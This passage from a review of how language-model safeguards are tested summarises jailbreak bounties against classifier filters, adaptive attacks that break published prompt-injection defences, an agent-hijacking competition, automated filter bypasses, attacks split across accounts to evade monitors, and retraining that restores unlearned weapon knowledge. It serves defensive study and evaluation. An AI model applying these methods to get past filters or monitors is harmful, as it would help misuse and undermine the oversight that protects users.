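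One report seemed to succeed completely because an error in the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifier, which is reasonable, although the error would have been just as useful to a criminal. They also found that the best reports mostly came from exploiting the scoring, either by asking a milder question or by getting a very long answer that happened to contain enough of the expected details.

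The prototype in this test refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for a commercial product. The blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's later, more practical version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. On 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a program, it cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

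The post also reports that nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the public demonstration, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It called another case borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of an answer and rework the prompt for some questions. The other two had no single method that worked on every question.

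The demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real weapon-maker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who repeatedly triggered them.

A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the company's "bug bounty program" had produced one universal jailbreak. That is true of the public demonstration but not of the invited programme. The two differed in system, questions and feedback, so their results are not evidence that attackers improved or that the classifiers got worse.

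### How long later versions lasted

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions with paid attackers and eight questions. They call a jailbreak "high-risk" if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five questions, and in the table they count it as universal if it gets such answers to all eight.

| Version | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
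|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | Four, after an average of 27 hours |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | One, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty programme |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None in about 1,736 hours |

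Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts who were not in the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The improvement in the last row is also less certain than it looks. If the final version had been no better than the first, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of producing one or none. Test conditions also varied, because the versions protected different Claude models and the team changed the questions and payments. The fall in refusals is better established, because the final version flagged 0.05 per cent of queries during a month's trial on real traffic.

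Part of that version reads Claude's activations, which takes almost no extra compute because the model produces them anyway. The defender therefore has white-box access to the model, while the customer attacking it sees only the answers.

Getting past the classifiers can also make the answers worse, because many jailbreaks require the model to disguise what it writes. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two jailbreaks on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 per cent correctly without a jailbreak, 49 per cent with one of them and 32 per cent with the other. A success rate that counts only whether the model answered would not measure this drop in accuracy.

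### Twelve defences against attackers who adapted

Anthropic's tests covered one company's filter, while *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers had usually tested these defences with a fixed collection of old attacks, much as Xin and colleagues tested filters, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead tailored their attacks to each defence.

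| Type of defence | Defences | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
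| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON | 95% |

These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Only some of the 12 were products, such as Google's Model Armor, and the researchers tested all 12 without the account rules of a commercial service.

The paper defines three levels of access: white-box, outputs with scores (grey-box in the terms used here) and text alone. Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence, so the results can't show how much each level of access helps an attacker. They did test the effect of knowing the defence in one case, MELON, where an automated search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without that knowledge and 95 per cent with it.

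The underlying model sometimes mattered more than the defence. The same search succeeded 75 per cent of the time on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but 99 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting. Some filters also made the assistant much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of ordinary tasks without a filter, but only 39 per cent with either Protect AI or PIGuard.

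Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants, who competed for $14,600 in ranked prizes and smaller awards for short attacks. In each of the 29 scenarios where they could compare people with the automated search, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search ran only once on each. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro to suggest attacks, and a search using a model from late 2026 might do better.

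The researchers set no limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence that falls to a cluster of ordinary processors within 24 hours isn't secure in the cryptographic sense, which requires that an attack need more computing power than anybody has. This standard is sound for someone who claims that a defence is robust, but a company may have a more modest aim and be satisfied if an attack costs more than most criminals would pay.

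Many of the attacks needed few queries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches took at most 13 queries with no defence and at most 46 with PIGuard, the filter that slowed them most. A limit of a few hundred queries would therefore have had little effect on the results.

### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

The largest of these tests concerned agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, for instance trying to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Prizes totaled $171,800.

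Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (3.4 per cent) succeeded. The prize money came to about $2.80 per success. The researchers report a higher success rate, 12.7 per cent, because they divided successes by user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour it was tested on.

Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, at 36.8 per cent compared with 4.2 per cent. This fits what happened to Copilot and Grok. However, participants chose which scenarios to attack and how hard to try, so the difference may not be due to the methods alone.

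The attacks transferred between models much better than the computed suffixes had. The researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single attempt produced forbidden behaviour in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models ten attempts were enough in nearly all scenarios. Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models transferred best, as Ball and colleagues had also found with suffixes. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

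One likely reason is that people wrote these attacks in language that any model can interpret, while a computed suffix may depend on accidental details of one model's weights. Selection also raised the success rates, since the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked and passed a stricter judge. The rates therefore show how often an attacker succeeds with a library of proven methods. Such an attacker needs little skill, but building the library took 1.8 million attempts.

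### What success means when attempts cost something

The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes an automated attack whose only feedback was whether a filter flagged each input. On accounts exempt from bans, the attack got past Anthropic's classifiers after about 660,000 queries and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 after about 800,000.

The queries cost only about $330 and $210, but as in the phishing contest, they were not the main cost. Labour cost far more, because the AI Security Institute spent months on development, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the work even with the institute's help. If three months' work takes one person 63 days, at the $400 a day used earlier for that contest, the labour comes to $25,200, or about 76 times the larger query bill.

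Development also has to happen only once. If finding a jailbreak costs F, each use costs c, and people use it n times before the provider blocks it, then

average cost per use = F/n + c.

If the fixed cost of a jailbreak (F) is $25,200, an attacker who can use it only once pays at least that much. If it works 1,000 times, each use costs about $25 plus the added cost per use (c). A provider can therefore make attacks more expensive without building a better filter, by detecting new jailbreaks quickly and so limiting how many times each one works (n). Anthropic did not test this in its demonstration, because it kept the same classifiers all week.

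The time an attack takes is a useful measure only if we know whose time was counted. The AI Security Institute's testers, who attack such systems for a living, got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to provide hacking tips in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The 27 hours in Anthropic's later tests were what successful bounty hunters said they had spent, while the 3,700 hours in the public demonstration include everyone who failed. At $50 an hour, that total would cost $185,000. The winning team spent only a fraction of those hours, but nobody could have known in advance whom to hire.

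The remaining obstacle for an attacker is the risk of losing the account. The people in the agent competition and the Institute's testers could fail hundreds of times without penalty, but an ordinary customer who did the same would probably lose access. How much that matters depends on whether the provider is watching and how easily the customer can open another account.

### Watching accounts instead of single queries

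If a filter judges each query separately, an attacker who has failed 10,000 times has the same chance on his next attempt as if it were his first. Account-level monitoring adds up the failures, which are often easier to recognise than the eventual success.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of honest queries, the rate at which Anthropic's latest version flagged ordinary traffic. A customer who sends 2,000 queries will be flagged once on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more flags is about one in nine million. An attacker still developing a jailbreak might have half his queries flagged and would reach ten flags after about 20 queries. The provider could investigate at that point, even if the filter missed the query that finally worked.

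Honest errors aren't really independent, because a chemistry teacher may set off the same filter every day. The content of the flagged queries can help separate such users from attackers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for many close variations of requests the system has already refused, which are a strong sign that somebody is working on a jailbreak. Catching more misuse can still mean flagging more harmless queries, slowing the service down or spending more on detection, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out.

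Attackers can respond to account bans by using more accounts. If the provider closes an account after ten flags, a search that sets off the filter 300,000 times needs 30,000 accounts. Most individuals could not run that many, but a large organisation might, since one network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 at once. Anthropic reports that such networks replace each banned account with a new one. It linked some of the accounts by their shared payment methods and by similar requests sent at coordinated times. It has also tightened identity checks for the educational, security research and start-up accounts that these networks exploited most.

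Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied an attacker who splits one harmful job among several accounts so that each conversation looks like ordinary software work. They cite a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 targets, and the company identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. In their simulation, a monitor that read one conversation at a time almost always caught earlier attacks that split a job within a single conversation, but caught only about 20 per cent of attacks spread over several accounts.

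Brown and colleagues instead group similar conversations from all customers, add up weak signs of trouble in each group, and have a language model read the most suspicious ones together. Their monitor caught the divided attacks about 30 per cent earlier and caused no noticeable delay for about 99 per cent of traffic. They then let testers with full knowledge of the monitor attack it for two months, and used the results to improve it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt on different accounts.

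The advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless conversations. Their largest simulations had 100 for every harmful one, while a real service would have far more. Such a system also has to compare what different customers write, which raises the privacy problem that Carlini and colleagues mentioned when discussing stolen weights.

Some attacks don't show the provider a series of failed attempts. A person who pastes in a working jailbreak may succeed on the first try, and someone who practises on an open-weight model fails where the provider can't see it. An attacker can also divide the work among several companies, as the distillers reportedly did. In an indirect prompt injection, the harmful text arrives through the victim's account, so closing that account would punish the wrong person. For these cases the provider still needs filters that work on a single query and limits on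 what the application can do.

### AI agents as testers

The need for skill has been one of the larger obstacles in all these tests, and AI agents are beginning to reduce it. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent made by their company, Dreadnode. The user says in ordinary language what to test, and the agent chooses from more than 45 known attacks, runs them, scores the answers and writes a report. In a trial on Meta's open-weight model Llama Scout, it succeeded about 85 per cent of the time with no human-written code.

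Dheekonda and colleagues say that this reduces weeks of work to hours. For a specialist paid $400 a day, three working weeks of labour would cost $6,000, while half a day would cost $200 plus the price of running the agent. The time estimate comes from the tool's makers, and a bare open-weight model is an easier target than a product with filters and account rules.

So far, automation mainly saves effort on known methods. Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategy in the attacks their automated search produced, and specialists carried out the AI Security Institute's months of development. But much of the skill in security testing is knowing which existing method to try next, and an agent can supply that knowledge to someone who has never studied the subject. Brown and colleagues also found that an open-weight model could solve more by using a stronger one. It solved none of a set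 of difficult security tasks when working alone, but 37 to 40 per cent when it directed a stronger commercial model without revealing the purpose of the work.

Cheaper skilled labour also helps defenders, since a company can repeat a full set of tests whenever it changes a model or a filter. Once labour is cheap, queries and accounts make up most of an attacker's costs. An agent that tries hundreds of variations on a commercial service also produces the repeated failures that account-level monitoring looks for.

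## 2025 and 2026: how much access a security test should assume

Researchers disagree about how much access a test of a language model should give its attackers. The people Anthropic paid to attack its classifiers could only send prompts and read the answers, while the testers who attacked Brown and colleagues' account monitor knew everything about it. For image classifiers, the standard was to assume full access, because a defence that withstands the strongest attacker also withstands weaker ones.

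Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that testers of large language models (LLMs) can still reason this way. Two of the four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, helped establish the older standards. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress, because attacks on LLMs are harder to define, search for and evaluate.

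### What became harder

Attacks on chatbots have no limit like the one on changes to an image's pixels, so it isn't clear which ones should count. A user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful output, but this reveals no new weakness. Attackers who have the model's weights also have more freedom than they used to. Retraining an image classifier until it fails would have been pointless, but someone who wants forbidden information from a language model can retrain it to provide that information and won't mind if it gets worse at everything else.

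Rando and colleagues say that programs used to beat people at finding the worst input for an image classifier, but that human experts now often find the best attacks on language models. They describe gradient searches over text as close to random search. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more mixed. Automated searches did better than some human contestants and got past two companies' filters without needing the target's gradient, which weakens the doubts about automation more than the doubts about gradients.

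Researchers usually use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defence may filter answers with a similar model. If both models miss the same kinds of harm, the defence will get a nearly perfect score while still letting those answers through.

### Replies from other researchers

The paper also discusses several opposing views, including the view that the field only looks worse because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues accept research on real products but want each paper to say whether it is reporting a practical danger or trying to advance scientific understanding. For advancing scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, exactly defined problems, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length.

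Other researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image classification errors, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole but not for pictures of cats. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same knowledge in many ways and can split a harmful request into questions that look harmless.

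A more practical view is that companies only need to make failures rare, by surrounding the model with several safeguards. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but object that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems. Their objection is fair, although it doesn't show that the safeguards fail.

Some researchers point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this is generally true of ordinary attacks, but say models have barely improved against the worst ones. As models become more capable, even a rare success can do more damage.

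### The worst-case argument applied to language models

The argument for white-box testing holds only if the test covers the real attacker's target and routes, and its search finds the strongest attack.

Most published white-box tests don't meet the condition that the tested system match the one customers use. Researchers outside the companies compute attacks on bare open-weight models, while customers use products with filters and account rules. A company can meet this condition by testing its own complete product, but only until it next changes that product.

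The condition about routes is in one respect easier to meet than it was for images, because testers may use any text. But a typical test is a single typed prompt, while real attackers can hold long conversations, plant instructions in an email, as in EchoLeak, or split a task among several accounts.

The condition about the search fails most clearly, because nobody can yet show that a search on a large language model would have found an attack if one existed. The search programs of early 2023 missed most of the known solutions, and a newer program's perfect score on Llama 2 7B doesn't show that it finds everything.

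Passing a white-box test is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand attacks by its customers. A failure, however, proves that some input makes the model misbehave and that training has not removed the behaviour. It can also refute a claim that a defence works in general. Computed suffixes transfer poorly to recent commercial models, which suggests that customers would often find it difficult to discover the same input without the weights.

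### Updates that nobody announces

Suppose one team reports in March that its jailbreak works on 40 per cent of requests to a chatbot, and another reports in June that a new jailbreak works on 20 per cent. The new jailbreak may be weaker, or the provider may have changed its filter in May. The second team could rerun the old jailbreak, but the provider may have blocked it after reading the first team's paper.

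Rando and colleagues say that such silent updates make it nearly impossible to reproduce or properly compare results on closed systems. For example, Gemini's resistance to Adversa's jailbreak increased in August 2026, and nobody outside Google knew what had changed.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators keep access to the same model after the company replaces it. Others could then repeat the tests, and developers could not report only their best runs. For tests of safeguards, the company would also have to preserve the filters and settings, because a new filter changes the system being tested even if the weights stay the same.

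A downloaded open-weight model never changes, which is a good reason for researchers to use one even if they care more about commercial products. But many researchers don't run these models themselves and instead rent them from a hosting company, which can withdraw them.

### The case for looking inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need to be able to do more than send prompts and read answers. An auditor can find a failure by querying the model, but no finite number of queries can rule out failures without further assumptions.

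They illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a chatbot gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. With black-box access, she can only collect examples and see whether the answers differ. With access to the model's internal calculations, she can check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If no such trace exists, the model can't be adjusting its answers to them. (In practice she would still depend on her tools, which might miss it.)

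Black-box access also prevents auditors from testing a filter separately from the model behind it. If a developer knows the test questions, it can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. For these reasons, Casper and colleagues recommend white-box audits even for a model that customers will only query.

Some of the evidence in "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" is out of date. In early 2024, the paper reported that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models, but such attacks have done much worse on later commercial models. It also acknowledged that manual attacks and automated black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones. Its argument still holds, because it recommended giving auditors white-box methods in addition to black-box ones, and the two find different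 kinds of failure.

The usual scale from black-box to white-box leaves out "outside-the-box" access, which means access to documents, source code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. For someone testing a filter, a description of how it works may be more useful than the model's weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box audits show how a system would behave in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than audits with deeper access. But the paper calls black-box access "minimally necessary" and leaves open when auditors need more, so the two papers disagree less than their difference in emphasis suggests.

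The main risk of deeper access is that it could help someone steal or copy the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box calculations on the developer's servers without letting them copy the weights, or having them work in a secure room at the company. They compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts who visit facilities in person. Remote access is harder to secure because information that helps an auditor, such as token probabilities, may also help a thief.

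In January 2026, outside evaluators still usually had black-box access and often had little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significantly more capable model, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

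Their proposal mainly concerns what a model can do. A company may give evaluators a version with no refusals or filters, which helps them measure the model's abilities but doesn't show how well the finished product protects those abilities from misuse. Tests of both versions are black-box, so a report that uses only the term "black-box evaluation" could describe either.

### Tests that alter the model

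Testers with a model's weights can also change them, which is called tampering. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, examined whether tampering reveals dangers that prompts miss. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, to Meta's open-weight Llama 3 8B. The targeted knowledge was biology that could help someone build a weapon. They then tried to recover it with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, and tested for it with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

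| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who only sent prompts to the second model in the table would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering restored nearly all of it. The last method resisted tampering better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

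The recovery took very little training, at most 16 steps with 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The model is unlikely to have learned so much biology in one step, so the unlearning probably hid the knowledge instead of removing it.

Che and colleagues compared the attacks on 65 versions of the model. On 64 of them, the better of two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. They then tried a prompt attack that the AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, and retraining matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Retraining can therefore give a cautious estimate of what future prompts might bring out, though the five exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. The sample also had limited variety, because all 65 versions came from the same small model and most were successive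 stages of eight training runs.

This estimate may be far too cautious for a company that keeps its weights secret. No prompt in the experiment raised the second model's score above 28 per cent, and a customer who can't tamper with the model might never get near 66 per cent. The higher figure is more useful as a warning of how bad a surprise could be.

Any attacker can tamper with an open-weight model. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tools for testing resistance to tampering, notes that the methods are becoming more accessible and that open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones. Developers have not always tested for tampering. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's published accounts of its safety tests for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention it.

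*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. The company retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. An attacker who can retrain the model is the right threat model for this decision, because OpenAI could not take the weights back after release. The result depends on how well OpenAI could retrain the model in 2025, and later attackers may do better.

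Someone who stole a model's weights would be in the same position as someone who downloads an open model. Filters and account rules normally stay on the company's servers, so the number of hours that Anthropic's classifiers withstood attack doesn't measure what the thief could do.

A closed product built on an open-weight model needs two separate tests, one for misuse of the model and one for the safety of subscribers' emails. Someone who wants the email assistant described at the start to write a fraudulent letter can instead download the same model and remove its safety training. The firm's filter can't prevent this, but the product still has to keep subscribers' emails safe. The firm should therefore assume attackers have full access to its model, however carefully it protects everything else.

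### Testing as a user would

Most people who might misuse a chatbot will never alter its weights, and some tests try to imitate them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard test from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. The attacker in this test sends a single prompt, sees the answer and can't try again.

They chose 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as violent crime and hate. They sent each request to eight open-weight models, first in plain words and then disguised by known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent for the plain requests to 18.65 per cent for the disguised ones. They call this increase of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

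The models varied widely around this average. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the disguised requests, and the judge may also have misclassified some answers.

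A low rate of unsafe answers to plain requests is a poor guide to how a model behaves under attack. Jailbreaks raised the rate most in the categories where it had been lowest. It rose from 1.56 to 16.67 per cent for violent crime and from 3.65 to 17.85 per cent for weapons of mass destruction and similar weapons, but fell from 20.31 to 17.67 per cent for sexual content.

None of these percentages is precise, because the automated judge made many mistakes. On a set of answers that people had also labelled, it missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9 per cent of the benchmark's answers even if all of them were safe, but the reported rate was only 18.65 per cent. The judge's error rates must have been different on the benchmark, so nobody can use the measured ones to correct the results.

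Maple and colleagues left out closed models because they wanted to control who kept copies of their prompts, and because some providers' terms may forbid such tests. Their benchmark imitates an ordinary customer but omits ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It describes the risk from a visitor to a website that runs one of the eight models, but not the risk from a determined attacker, who could download the model and tamper with it.

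The benchmark also excludes multi-turn conversations, images, agents with tools, attempts to extract the system prompt, and any change to the weights. MLCommons keeps the jailbreaks secret to stop developers from training their models to pass, so only approved reviewers can repeat the test exactly. Its own team could not reproduce some of the success rates in the original papers, partly because those papers had defined success differently. The team also lost two of its ten chosen models when the hosting company changed what it offered.

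For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested closed models through their APIs in June and July 2026. They combined known jailbreaks in 1,000 random ways, and an expert chose another 500 combinations. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

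| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

This is useful evidence about products that people could buy, and it shows that a model's maker can matter more than the attacker's skill. A model with no successful attacks may still be vulnerable, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a summary from the researchers' organisation, calls the test "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share could plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent. There were over 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 might work. The researchers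 also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which they expect to do better against the strongest models.

A test that allows only one attempt understates what an attacker who keeps trying could do. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) makes this criticism of several benchmarks, including the MLCommons series, though Cisco has a commercial interest because it sells AI security products. In December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 44 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 13 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

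### Matching the access to the question

| Question | Access the test needs | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Is this product safe to release? | Black-box access to the complete product, with many attempts, long conversations and control of some pages or emails that it reads; the developer should also test the model and filters separately with full access | How much effort known kinds of attack take against this version |
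| Does this defence work in principle? | White-box access to the defence and the model, for attackers who know the design and have time to adapt | One successful attack refutes a claim of complete protection; survival is only as convincing as the search |
| What could a thief do, or anyone who downloads the model? | The weights, freedom to retrain them, and no filters or account rules | A cautious estimate of the harm that the model itself could enable |
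| Can other researchers check a published result? | Lasting access to the same model, filters and settings, and to the original attacks and judge | Whether the result holds up when someone else repeats the test |
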